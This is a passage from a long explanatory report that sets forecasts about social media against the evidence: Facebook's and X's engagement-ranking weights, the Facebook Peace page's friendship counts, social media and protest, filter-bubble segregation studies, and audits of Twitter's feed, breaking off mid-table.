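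The most important claim was that time on Facebook would be more valuable, and the evidence is mostly against it. Users found posts from close friends more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, as Facebook had hoped. But when its data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse, and Hagey and Horwitz conclude that the weight on comments and reshares did more harm than the emphasis on close friends did good. The press accounts don't establish whether these users were compared with a group that kept the old ranking, and they include no measure of well-being. Whether the time became more valuable is therefore undecided, though for news and politics the evidence leans toward it having become less valuable.

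### The weights X has published

Twitter, since renamed X, published much of its ranking code in March 2023, including a file of weights. A reply was worth 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. A reply that the post's author then engaged with was worth 75, as much as 150 likes. According to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found the file and thought the formula was very similar to Facebook's MSI formula. Twitter had already updated the weights once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* analyzed them.

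*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the version of the code that X released in 2025 backward from the finished timeline. It found 13 points where the running code depended on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. These gaps were concentrated in the parts that filter and rank posts. Outsiders also can't confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

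In August 2026, X released a much larger version with the current weights, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Social Media Today lists the main ones:

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
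| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, explains that the weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will take each action. Reports are so rare that they need a very large weight to have any influence. If a viewer has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting a post, the penalty is 0.001 × 234 = 0.234, about as much as a 47 percent chance of a like would add. The ratio of the weights, 234 / 0.5 = 468, therefore doesn't mean that one report cancels 468 likes, as many people concluded.

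The reply weight had fallen from 13.5 to 5 since 2023, but when Li and Gao put the new weights into their reconstruction of the 2023 algorithm, the order of posts barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.995 between the old order and the new. Varying the weight according to whose post receives the reply can matter more. X now adds 15 to the reply weight, making it 20, for original posts by someone the viewer follows and who follows the viewer back. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, explained the change in August 2026 in response to an audit of the feed, writing that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait because angry replies caused people to see more of the same, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. Bier called the change a "15x boost", but it makes replies to these posts count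 four times as much.

An invented example shows how the extra points can affect a post's score. A viewer has a 30 percent chance of liking a friend's post and a 2 percent chance of replying to it. The same viewer has a 2 percent chance of liking a stranger's provocative post, a 15 percent chance of replying to it and a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it. X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75.

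Friend, before the change: (0.30 × 0.5) + (0.02 × 5) = 0.25

Friend, after the change: (0.30 × 0.5) + (0.02 × 20) = 0.55

Stranger: 0.75 × [(0.02 × 0.5) + (0.15 × 5) − (0.001 × 234)] = 0.39

X now ranks friends' posts above strangers' posts, reversing its earlier order. It is making nearly the same bet that Facebook made in 2018, that a conversation with a friend is worth more than one with a stranger. The ranker still can't predict whether the friends' conversation will be pleasant.

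X has kept changing its ranking weights. Mick read the early December 2026 release with the help of an AI model and found, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, that the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had changed to −55.72. X has also begun labeling posts that fish for replies, and says in its description of the label that predicted replies to these posts won't count toward their ranking. Mick thinks this rule is probably in force, but the public code doesn't include the last switch that would turn it on.

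## Forecasts of peace and democracy, 2009 to 2013

In October 2009, Facebook and Stanford University's Persuasive Technology Lab launched a page called Peace on Facebook. The company said that by letting people from diverse backgrounds connect and share ideas, "we can decrease world conflict in the short and long term" (Taipei Times, 2009). BJ Fogg, who directed the lab, was confident that many kinds of innovation could bring about "substantial global peace" within 30 years.

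openDemocracy's *Why has the Internet changed so little?* quotes an earlier expression of the same hope, the Republican politician Vern Ehlers's 1995 prediction that the internet would create "a community of informed, interacting, and tolerant world citizens". Facebook's page reported each day how many friendships users had formed across various divides in the previous 24 hours. One day's figures that October were 7,339 between Indians and Pakistanis, 5,158 between Israelis and Palestinians, and 667 between Sunni and Shiite Muslims.

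### Counting friendships between Israelis and Palestinians

Whether 5,158 is a large number depends on how many friendships Israelis and Palestinians were forming in total, which Facebook didn't publish. Ethan Zuckerman, an internet researcher at Harvard, made a rough estimate in July 2010, when the daily count stood at 15,747. Zuckerman, in *Counting International Connections on Facebook*, combined the number of users in the two populations (3,006,460 Israelis and 84,240 Palestinians) with Facebook's figure of 130 friends for the average user:

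3,090,700 users × 130 friends ≈ 402 million friendships

15,747 a day × 365 days ≈ 5.7 million a year

5.7 million / 402 million ≈ 1.4%

Zuckerman called the choice of one year arbitrary, since people build up their 130 friends over a longer or shorter time. The same method gave only 0.12 percent for Greeks and Turks, whose countries had last fought a major war in 1922. If the share measured goodwill, Israelis and Palestinians would be on far better terms than Greeks and Turks. Zuckerman suggested it was more likely that many of the friendships were between Palestinians on either side of the border, since about 20 percent of Israel's population are Arab citizens, mostly of Palestinian origin.

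Nicholas John, a communication researcher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, later doubted the counts themselves. For *Transparency, Research and Facebook* (2017), he recorded them daily from August 2016 and recovered counts for 68 earlier days from an internet archive. The table combines his averages with the single-day counts above and a weekly total from *“Likes” for Peace* (Mor, Ron and Maoz, 2016).

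| Period | New Israeli-Palestinian friendships per day |
|---|---|
| One day in October 2009 | 5,158 |
| One day in July 2010 | 15,747 |
| 2010, average | 10,813 |
| 2012, average | 20,304 |
| One week in April 2015, average | 8,785 |
| 2016, average | 236,303 |
| January 2017, average | About 255,000 |

Between 2010 and 2016 the average rose 22-fold, while the number of Israeli users rose by only about half. Most of the increase came in a sudden jump around the start of 2016. The Stanford Peace Innovation Lab, which grew out of the original partnership, said it didn't know exactly why the average had risen, but took the rise to mean that more Israelis and Palestinians could get to know each other as human beings.

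John checked the numbers against a representative survey of 1,005 Jewish Israelis who used the internet. Of the Facebook users among them, 93.3 percent had made no friends in the Palestinian territories in the previous six months. To account for the rest of the reported friendships, every Palestinian citizen of Israel would have needed to make more than 30. The January 2017 total also implied that the 1.7 million Facebook users in the Palestinian territories had made an average of 4.6 Israeli friends each in a single month. The counts followed a weekly cycle that didn't match Israelis' use of Facebook, and the cycle didn't change during a series of Jewish holidays in October 2016.

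John emailed Facebook for over a month without getting an explanation. The page stopped updating around that time but still presented its last numbers as new, according to *Social Media Bullshit on the Facebook 'Peace' Page* (Bruns, 2017), a report of a talk John gave.

Even accurate counts would not have tested the forecast, because the page measured only friendships. For Facebook to reduce conflict, those friendships would have to change people's attitudes, and the new attitudes would have to influence governments and armed groups enough that there was less violence than there would have been otherwise. The Stanford lab compared the friendships with events, and found that friending fell when Israel and armed groups in Gaza fought in November 2012 and recovered after the cease-fire. This suggests that conflict affects friendship, but the forecast was about the opposite effect.

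Mor and colleagues studied 3,565 comments and replies on a Facebook page that Palestinian citizens of Israel had set up in 2014 to reach Jewish Israelis. Posts about Palestinian suffering drew mostly negative comments from Jewish readers, some of whom accused Palestinians of hypocrisy. Posts by moderate Palestinians who called for peace drew more sympathy. The study covered one page for about four weeks, soon after a war, but it shows that contact between opposing groups can provoke hostility as well as reduce it.

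Some of the friendships mattered to the people in them. Onnik Krikorian, a British journalist living in Armenia, told Zuckerman that Armenians and Azerbaijanis had no neutral place to meet except online. He knew three or so Azerbaijanis in 2008, and two years later he was in almost daily contact with dozens. Armenia and Azerbaijan went to war again in 2020. The war doesn't prove that such friendships were useless, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. Facebook's peace forecast remains unresolved for the same reason.

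### Zuckerberg's letters of 2012 and 2017

Mark Zuckerberg made the exposure forecast himself in a letter to investors in February 2012, before Facebook's initial public offering. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Zuckerberg* reprints it in full. He argued that people who share more, even if only with close friends and family, create a more open culture in which people understand each other's lives better. He said this leads to more and stronger relationships and "helps people get exposed to a greater number of diverse perspectives". He also expected governments to become more responsive to concerns that citizens raised directly. He gave no date or measure for either prediction. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's model implies that new relationships bring new perspectives only if the new friends differ from the old ones.

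By February 2017, after Britain's vote to leave the European Union and the election of Donald Trump, Zuckerberg was less sure. In an open letter that Ingram (2017) published as *Here’s the Full Text of Mark Zuckerberg’s Manifesto*, he wrote that giving everyone a voice had increased the diversity of ideas but might "fragment our shared sense of reality". He thought widely shared short posts reward simplicity and can push people toward extremes.

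But he kept the forecast that social media would expose people to more viewpoints, and said it had already come true. Social media, he wrote, "already provides more diverse viewpoints than traditional media ever has", because even people whose friends are mostly like them know some who aren't. He no longer assumed that this exposure does people good, and cited research in which showing people an article from the opposing side deepened polarization. He suggested that people first get to know each other through things they have in common, such as sports teams. Many of the experts surveyed in 2007–08 had already doubted that wider exposure would make people more tolerant. A year after the letter, Facebook changed its feed to favor conversations.

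### Iran in 2009 and the Arab uprisings

Other forecasters expected social media to bring down dictators. When Iranians protested against a disputed election result in June 2009, the journalist Andrew Sullivan wrote, "The revolution will be Twittered!" The US State Department asked Twitter to delay planned maintenance so that protesters could keep using it. In January 2010 Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, made internet freedom a priority of American foreign policy.

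Evgeny Morozov, a writer from Belarus, collected predictions of this kind in his book *The Net Delusion*. Its chapter *Texting Like It's 1989* argues that they rested on an analogy with the Cold War, in which bloggers were the new dissidents and censorship was the new Berlin Wall. Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, thought that "cyber walls are as certain to fall as the walls of concrete once did". Mark Palmer, a former American ambassador to Hungary, called the internet "a force multiplier for democracy and an expense multiplier for dictators". Unusually, Palmer set a deadline in the subtitle of his 2003 book, which promised to explain how to oust the world's last dictators by 2025. Many dictators remain in power after that date, although Palmer was proposing a plan and could say that governments never followed it.

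The evidence from Iran was thin. Morozov found that Iran had only 19,235 registered Twitter accounts just before the protests, or 0.027 percent of the population, according to a review on the website of the bookseller Powell's. According to *The New Net Delusion* in The New Atlantis, he also cited an analysis that found as few as 60 active accounts in Tehran and traced most tweets supporting the protests to other countries. Most protesters can't have organized through Twitter, though these figures don't rule out a role for Facebook or text messages.

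The uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010 and spread across the Arab world in 2011 seemed to prove the optimists right, but the openDemocracy article attributes them to deeper causes such as youth unemployment, food prices and resentment of corrupt elites. It notes that of the six countries with active revolts (Tunisia, Egypt, Libya, Bahrain, Syria and Yemen), only Bahrain was among the top five Arab countries for internet use and Facebook membership. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had far more people online and no revolt. The article also notes that strikes and protests in Egypt and Tunisia went back to the 1980s.

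This is good evidence that internet access doesn't cause revolutions by itself. It is weaker evidence that access made no difference, because richer countries have both more internet users and governments that can afford to buy off discontent. A fair test would compare places with similar grievances but different levels of access. The large review by Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, discussed below, found no causal studies of political participation in authoritarian regimes in the Middle East or Africa, so the most famous claim about social media and revolution remains undecided.

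### Morozov's counter-forecast

Morozov had once shared the optimists' hopes, and spent about three years training bloggers and activists in the former Soviet Union. Morozov and Myers's *The Net Delusion* (2011), the transcript of a talk he gave that January, lays out what he expected governments to do:

- They would censor selectively. A government could let investment bankers read anything while restricting human rights activists, and could tell them apart by their online friends and reading habits. This would let it censor without harming the economy.
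- They would pay bloggers to spread propaganda and to discredit dissidents, for example by accusing them of taking foreign money, which works better than deleting a post that 200 other blogs may copy.
- They would use face recognition to match photographs of protests with pictures that activists had posted from parties.
- They would promote domestic rivals to Facebook and Twitter, which are easier to control.

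Some of this was already happening. After the 2009 protests, Iranian state news sites published protesters' own photographs with unidentified faces circled in red and asked readers to name them. In Belarus, police arrested 600 people at a protest in December 2010, and the government reportedly asked mobile phone companies who else had been there.

Morozov also distinguished between making protests more effective and making them more likely. He accepted that Twitter and Facebook had helped get Tunisians into the streets. But he feared that most people in authoritarian countries would go online for entertainment, and that activists would sign petitions on Facebook instead of protesting. He cited East Germany, where about 80 percent of the territory could receive Western television. People without access to it were more politically active and applied for more exit visas.

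Morozov's claims about how governments would behave were easier to check than the optimists' claims, because checking them doesn't require a counterfactual. The cases from Iran and Belarus confirm his forecast that states would use these tools for surveillance. He was less accurate about censorship. He expected less of it overall, but in spring 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia banned most of the social media platforms that bypassed its state-controlled media. These cases don't settle whether the internet helped dictators more than their opponents. A Times Higher Education review of his book, *The Net Delusion*, noted that Morozov himself admitted there was no very good evidence on how the internet affects politics.

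### VKontakte and the Russian protests of 2011

Better evidence came from Russia, where large protests broke out in 2011 and the dominant social network was VKontakte, or VK. Comparing cities with many and few VK users would prove little, because those with many might also have had more young or discontented people. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) instead compared cities that had sent students to university with VK's founder, and so had a head start in adopting VK, with cities that had sent students there several years earlier or later. Both groups had similar ties to the university, so any difference in protests should be due to VK, as long as nothing else set the founder's years apart.

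"Social Media and Protest Participation: Evidence from Russia" (2020) found that the social network VK increased protest activity. This counts against Morozov's fear that social media would keep people at home, at least in Russia in 2011. VK was also the kind of domestic network he expected governments to control.

But VK didn't work the way the optimists had imagined. Enikolopov and colleagues found that it increased support for the government, and they found no evidence that it increased polarization. Their results suggest that VK led to protests by making them easier to coordinate, not by spreading criticism of the government. This would fit with two other findings: cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, and VK had an effect only where its use passed a threshold. Someone deciding whether to join a protest wants to know that many others will come, which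 is hard to learn if half of them are on another network or hardly anyone is online.

Other groups can coordinate in the same way. Research on Russia also found that social media increased xenophobic violence, but only in areas where nationalist feeling was already strong. The effect was greatest for attacks with several perpetrators, which require more coordination. This is the clearest evidence against the hope that connection would bring peace, although it concerns hate crimes within one country, not conflict between countries.

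### The evidence across countries

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) covers 496 articles on digital media and politics, and records whether each association was good or bad for democracy. More use of digital media generally went with more political participation and, somewhat less consistently, with more political knowledge and more varied news. It also went with less trust in institutions and more polarization, populism and hate.

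Only 24 of the articles had designs that could show cause and effect, and their findings were mostly similar to those of the rest. Digital media increased support for far-right populists in Europe. In authoritarian countries in Asia, unrestricted internet access reduced trust in the political system, and in Malaysia it reduced support for an authoritarian populist government. The social network VK, however, increased support for the Russian government.

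The review counts results by direction, not size, so a trivial effect counts as much as a large one. The beneficial findings for outcomes such as participation and knowledge may also be less reliable than they appear. Studies that didn't share their data reported 103 beneficial associations and 33 harmful ones, while studies that did share it reported 19 beneficial and 14 harmful.

*A Comment on "A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence"* (Xia, Ye and Debnath, 2025) repeated the review and added 110 newer papers, published up to March 2024. It found a few minor coding errors and reached the same main conclusions. The pattern therefore persists in newer research, but repeating the same method doesn't settle how much of the pattern digital media caused. Lisa Oswald, who co-led the original review, called the growing evidence "correlative" in the Max Planck Institute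 for Human Development's *The evidence is piling up*, and said researchers urgently need to find out "What causes what?"

### Why autocracies and democracies differ

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found most of the beneficial effects in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and most of the harmful ones in Europe, the United States and, to some extent, Russia. Part of this contrast comes from how people judge the same effect. Digital media tend to reduce trust in government in both kinds of country. This looks harmful in an established democracy, but under a dictatorship it may be a step toward freedom, and Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues leave that judgment to readers. Researchers also study participation differently, concentrating on voting in established democracies and on protest elsewhere.

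Some of the difference is probably real. Where a state controls the news and bans opposition groups, a social network gives people a new way to read freely and organize with strangers. Citizens of established democracies already had a free press and legal parties, so the people who gain most from a new network may be those whom editors and party leaders had kept out. These include neglected minorities but also populists, who benefit more from digital platforms than established politicians do, according to several studies in the review.

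Existing institutions matter among democracies too. Right-leaning digital media increased far-right votes, especially in Southern Europe. In Northern Europe, public broadcasting and news media with high journalistic standards appear to have weakened the effect.

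## The filter bubble forecast and its tests, 2011 to 2026

In his 2012 letter to investors, Mark Zuckerberg assumed that people who connected on Facebook would see more perspectives. Eli Pariser, board president of the liberal campaign group MoveOn.org, had predicted the opposite a year earlier in his book *The Filter Bubble*. He had noticed his conservative friends disappearing from his Facebook feed after he clicked on their links less often than on liberals' links. Google had begun tailoring search results to each user in December 2009, according to Pariser's publisher, Penguin Random House.

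Pariser expected such personalization to spread across the web. According to the book's blurb on Goodreads, people would receive "mainly news that is pleasant, familiar and confirms our beliefs", and wouldn't know what the filters had hidden. In an extract in Outlook Business' *Cause for Concern*, he argues that a filter bubble differs from a partisan television channel such as Fox News because people don't choose to enter it, can't see its slant from inside, and are each alone in it rather than sharing it with millions of others. A friend of his who searched for BP got more investment news than she expected and never found out why.

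The forecast combines three claims that need different tests:

1. People's exposure to opposing views narrows.
2. Algorithms narrow it, more than people's own choices do.
3. The narrowing makes people more polarized.

Sunstein had already made the first and third claims, but he expected people to do the filtering themselves. Testing the third requires experiments that change people's feeds and then measure their attitudes, and a later section covers those experiments. Pariser was right that the filters were hard to notice. When Eslami and colleagues (2015) interviewed 40 Facebook users, 25 of them hadn't realized that software was selecting the posts they saw.

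### How separate the two sides' news was

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2011), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, adapted an index from research on racial segregation. They estimated the conservative share of each news site's audience, averaged it over the sites conservatives visited, and subtracted the average over the sites liberals visited. The index is 0 if everyone reads the same site and 100 if the two groups have no site in common.

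"Ideological Segregation Online and Offline," a 2011 paper by Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, used 2009 data on website audiences to measure how far liberals and conservatives visited different news sites. The average liberal visited sites whose audience was 53.1 percent conservative, and the average conservative visited sites whose audience was 60.6 percent conservative. The gap between them, 7.5 points, is the paper's isolation index for online news. The index was 1.8 for broadcast television news, 3.3 for cable, 4.8 for local newspapers and 10.4 for national newspapers. For all news combined it was 5.1, and without the internet it would have been 4.1. The internet had therefore made Americans' news only slightly more segregated, contrary to the forecast that it would confine people to views like their own, and news sites were much less segregated than people's contacts with neighbors,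 coworkers and family.

In *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (2016), Flaxman, Goel and Rao used the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online to study how people reached the news. They scored 100 outlets from 0 to 1 by how conservative each outlet's readers were. For two randomly chosen people, the average scores of the outlets they read typically differed by 0.11. The gap was larger for articles people reached through social networks or search engines, but these routes also brought them more material from the side they liked less.

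These two findings are compatible. Suppose a liberal who visits only CNN's home page starts getting news from Facebook, where eight links in ten go to left-wing sites and two go to Fox News. The average slant of her news moves left, further from a typical conservative's, although she also sees Fox News for the first time. Neither effect was large, because most people got their news by visiting the home pages of mainstream outlets.

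The 2020 figures for Facebook are much higher. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) covered 208 million American users around that year's election. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the index for the political news people saw was about 0.35 across 35,000 websites, or 35 on Gentzkow and Shapiro's scale. González-Bailón and colleagues also found a substantial set of sources that only conservatives read, with no liberal equivalent.

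Part of the difference between 7.5 and 35 comes from what the researchers counted. The Facebook study covered only political news and excluded users near the political center from both groups, which raises the index. Lazer also told Northeastern Global News that earlier studies had mostly analyzed visits to websites, not what people saw on social media. On Facebook, news from Pages and groups was much more segregated than news from friends, because people keep friends they disagree with but rarely follow a Page they disagree with.

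Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, measured everything in users' Facebook feeds, including family photographs. The median user got 50.4 percent of their feed from friends, Pages and groups on their own political side and 14.7 percent from the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from their own side. News made up only 6.7 percent of the median user's feed.

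### Sites, stories and minutes

The results also depend on whether researchers count websites or individual stories. Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives all read *The New York Times*, but the liberals read only its liberal columnists and the conservatives only its conservative ones. Segregation is 0 when counted by site, because everyone visits the same one, but at its maximum when counted by story, because no story has readers from both sides. Judging by a comparison in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues, 2026), the same Facebook data give a segregation index of 0.35 by site and nearly 0.5 by story.

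But counting by story can exaggerate the difference. Braghieri and colleagues found an Associated Press article that four outlets had published word for word. Its readers on NBC News were mostly liberal and its readers in the *New York Post* mostly conservative, so the index for the four copies was 0.10, even though everyone had read the same text.

To avoid this problem, they trained a language model to rate the slant of articles from their content and applied it to about a million articles that leading American outlets published in 2019. About 70 percent of the variation in slant was between articles in the same outlet. The difference in slant between the articles Republicans and Democrats clicked on through Facebook was nearly as large as the difference between the average *New York Times* and Fox News article. This partisan difference in clicks was 53 percent larger than it would have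 appeared using each outlet's average slant for all its articles.

The same study also measured the partisan gap in a separate panel of people who let researchers record their browsing. The gap was 0.52 points on a five-point scale when a visit began on social media and 0.50 when people went straight to an outlet's home page, which suggests that social media is not solely responsible for it. When people went to home pages, the gap arose because the two sides chose different outlets, though they read similar articles within them. When people came from social media, the two sides also appeared to read different articles within the same outlet.

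Measured segregation also depends on how long a visit must last to be counted. Many studies count any visit of three seconds or more. Mangold, Schoch and Stier (2024), in *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure*, followed more than 7,000 people in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States, and compared that threshold with one of 120 seconds. Segregation was higher for the longer visits and for political news, and in the United States it approached 0.3 for long visits to political articles. People seem to glance at a mixture of sources but spend their time on those they agree with. At least half of the participants in every country never spent two minutes on a political article in three months, although the study missed whatever they read on their phones.

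### How much of the narrowing comes from ranking

Pariser's second claim was about algorithms, so a test has to separate their effect from that of people's choices. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, who all worked for Facebook, did this in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015) for 10.1 million Americans who stated their politics on their profiles. They called a news story cross-cutting if mostly people from the other side shared it, and tracked how the proportion of such stories changed between the whole network and what the user clicked.

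| Stories | Cross-cutting, for liberals | Cross-cutting, for conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown in the feed | about 22.5% | about 34% |
| Clicked on | about 21% | about 30% |

The last two rows are calculated from the effects that Bakshy and colleagues reported, with every story treated as either cross-cutting or agreeable. Ranking made cross-cutting stories 8 percent less likely than agreeable ones to appear for liberals, and 5 percent less likely for conservatives. Among the stories that appeared, liberals were 6 percent less likely to click on a cross-cutting story than an agreeable one, and conservatives were 17 percent less likely.

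Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure to opposing political views more than algorithms did. This is clearly true if choosing friends counts as an individual choice. If only clicks count, it is true for conservatives but not for liberals, for whom ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicking. The effects of ranking and clicking are also hard to separate, because the ranking algorithm used data from earlier clicks.

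González-Bailón and colleagues made a similar comparison for 2020 and found that the news users saw was more segregated than the news they could have seen. Solomon Messing, who had worked on the 2015 study and since left Facebook, objected in a letter to *Science*. In *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), he pointed out that segregation increased when the researchers counted by site, but that ranking made no meaningful difference overall when they counted by story. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, he suggested that links to YouTube might explain the difference. YouTube carries videos from both extremes, so it seems moderate as a site. If ranking demotes links to YouTube, the feed will look more segregated by site even if individual stories are no more partisan.

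In a reply published with the letter, González-Bailón and Lazer said that ranking increased segregation among stories shared by friends and Pages but greatly reduced it among stories shared in groups. They couldn't explain the difference. Messing's average of roughly zero therefore seems correct, but it combines effects in opposite directions.

An experiment during the same election gives more direct evidence because it shows what users would have seen without ranking. Researchers switched some consenting Facebook users to a chronological feed. According to Iyer, sources on the user's own side supplied 53.7 percent of the ranked feed and 48.1 percent of the chronological one, while sources on the other side supplied 20.7 and 18.7 percent. Ranking increased both shares and reduced the share from politically mixed sources. Users saw about 2.6 times as much from their own side as from the other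 side with either feed.

So most of the narrowing happened before ranking. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that at least 60 percent of the partisan gap in the news people saw would have remained if feeds had just shown what friends shared. But Facebook also recommends friends, Pages and groups, so its algorithms influenced which posts were available to rank. None of these studies measures that effect.

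### Meeting the other side's most hostile members

Studies of filter bubbles measure how often people see the other side. A rival account is that people do meet their opponents online, but mostly the most hostile ones, and think worse of the rest as a result. If so, more exposure can do harm, as Jamais Cascio warned in 2008.

A few very active people can produce this distortion even without ranking. Suppose a user's feed draws on 1,000 people from the other party. Fifty of them are furious and each post about politics 20 times a day, while the other 950 each do so once every ten days. The furious 50 then write 1,000 posts a day and the rest write 95, so 5 percent of the people write 91 percent of the political posts the user sees. This feed would still count as diverse by the measures used above. Real imbalances can be as large. Pew found in 2019 that a tenth of American adults on Twitter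 wrote 97 percent of the tweets about national politics.

People seem to mistake the loudest users for typical ones. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) found in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* that participants thought 43 percent of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments, when only about 3 percent had. The psychologist Jay Van Bavel once hoped that social media would reflect society. He now argues, in *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026), that a small set of extreme voices dominates discussion and misleads everyone else about public opinion. Ranking could make this worse, and researchers have audited X to test whether it does.

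*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated a bare network, without engagement-based ranking, in which language models played users who could post, repost and follow one another. Partisan clusters still formed, and more extreme users got more attention. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that such ranking isn't essential to either outcome, because language models may imitate the stereotype of a partisan better than they imitate people.

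*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, is the best-known experiment on exposure to the other side. The researchers surveyed Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, then offered a random group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organizations and other prominent voices on the opposing side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative on policy. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but that change was small enough to be due to chance.

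This counts against the assumption, shared by the early optimists and Pariser, that seeing opposing views moderates people. It supports the rival account less strongly, because the messages came from prominent figures and organizations rather than furious strangers, and the survey measured opinions on policy rather than dislike of the other party. People paid to read a stream of their opponents' messages may also react differently from people who come across a few among posts from friends.

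### Törnberg's model of sorting

Petter Törnberg (2022), in *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting*, offered a mechanism that needs neither isolation nor hostility. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Törnberg attributes its growth to sorting, in which disagreements that used to cut across party lines come to follow them. The model works roughly like this:

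1. Everyone has a fixed party and a set of opinions and tastes that can change.
2. People are more likely to influence each other the more they already have in common, including their party.
3. Influence means that one person copies an opinion or taste from the other, so the two become more alike.
4. A setting determines how often people interact with someone from anywhere in the country and not from their own neighborhood.

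In a hypothetical country of many towns, each split equally between Democrats and Republicans, people hold opinions on ten yes-or-no issues. If they interact only with neighbors, each town gradually settles on answers that both parties share and that differ from other towns' answers by chance. Two Democrats from different towns then agree on about five of the ten issues, as do a Democrat and a Republican from different towns, so a person's party does not predict their opinions.

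When people can interact across the country, a Democrat can find people elsewhere who share her party and most of her views, and she copies her remaining views from them. In the extreme case, all Democrats end up with one set of answers and all Republicans with another. If the two sets happen to match on five of the ten issues, neighbors from opposite parties, who used to agree on all ten, now agree on only five, even though no interaction pushed anyone apart. Anyone who disagrees with a Democrat on one of the other five issues disagrees with her on all five.

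In Törnberg's model, as in Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's, distance had kept people in mixed groups. His result shows that wider contact could sort people into camps, not that it has. The result also depends on neighborhoods being less sorted than online contacts, which may not be true of the United States. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025) matched Twitter users to voter records covering 180 million Americans. The users' online networks leaned toward their own party, but less than their neighborhoods did.

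### Verdicts on diversity and isolation

The optimistic forecast that people would see more diverse material has partly come true. Social networks and search engines show people more material from the other political side than they see by visiting their favorite sites, and Twitter users' networks are more politically mixed than their neighborhoods. But people see far less from the other side than they would in a random selection, and in 2009 online news was more politically segregated than most of the older media. Nearly all of this evidence concerns left and right in American politics. Licklider and Taylor had promised access to every field and discipline, and these studies don't measure whether people now read about a wider range of subjects.

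The pessimistic forecast of isolation has also partly come true. About a fifth of Facebook users get more than three-quarters of their feed from their own political side, and some conservative sources have almost no liberal readers, but most people's feeds are more mixed than Pariser expected. The evidence is weaker for his claim that algorithms would narrow what people see. Facebook's ranking narrowed feeds slightly in 2014 and little or not at all on average in 2020, when feeds still consisted mainly of posts from friends, Pages and groups that users had chosen. It is still unclear whether the claim holds for feeds made up largely of recommended videos from strangers, which are closer to what Pariser described.

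## What engagement-based ranking selects, measured from 2021 to 2026

Engagement-based ranking relies on predictions of what users will do, so it may favor posts they would not have asked for. Researchers test for this by comparing ranked feeds with chronological ones. On Facebook in 2020, ranking only modestly changed how much people saw from each political side. But feeds with the same political mix can differ greatly in tone, and most of the evidence on tone comes from Twitter, now X.

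### Early audits of Twitter

Twitter could measure the effects of ranking better than outsiders could because it had kept a random group of users, including nearly 2 million active accounts a day, on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) used this group to estimate how much ranking increased the reach of tweets by elected legislators in seven countries. In six of them, the mainstream right gained more than the mainstream left. The comparison does not show what the tweets were like or whether users wanted them.

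Outside researchers had to rely on volunteers. For *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023), Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi recruited Twitter users in France who let a browser extension record their feeds. The researchers looked at tweets from accounts the volunteers followed, and measured amplification by comparing each kind of tweet's share of those published with its share of those the volunteers saw. If left-wing accounts wrote 20 percent of the tweets published and 30 percent of those the volunteers saw, their amplification would be 50 percent.

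The feeds overrepresented toxic and emotional tweets and underrepresented neutral ones. Ranking amplified like-minded accounts by about 20 percent for left-wing volunteers, but for center-right volunteers it favored accounts further to the right over like-minded ones. That second result is uncertain because only 33 volunteers were center-right. Accounts with the fewest followers got about twice their share of attention, so ranking did not simply favor famous accounts.

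Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, collected the first 100 posts that American users would see under each of X's two settings in the summer of 2023. The median post in the ranked feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. The mix of posts also changed:

| Posts | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
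| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
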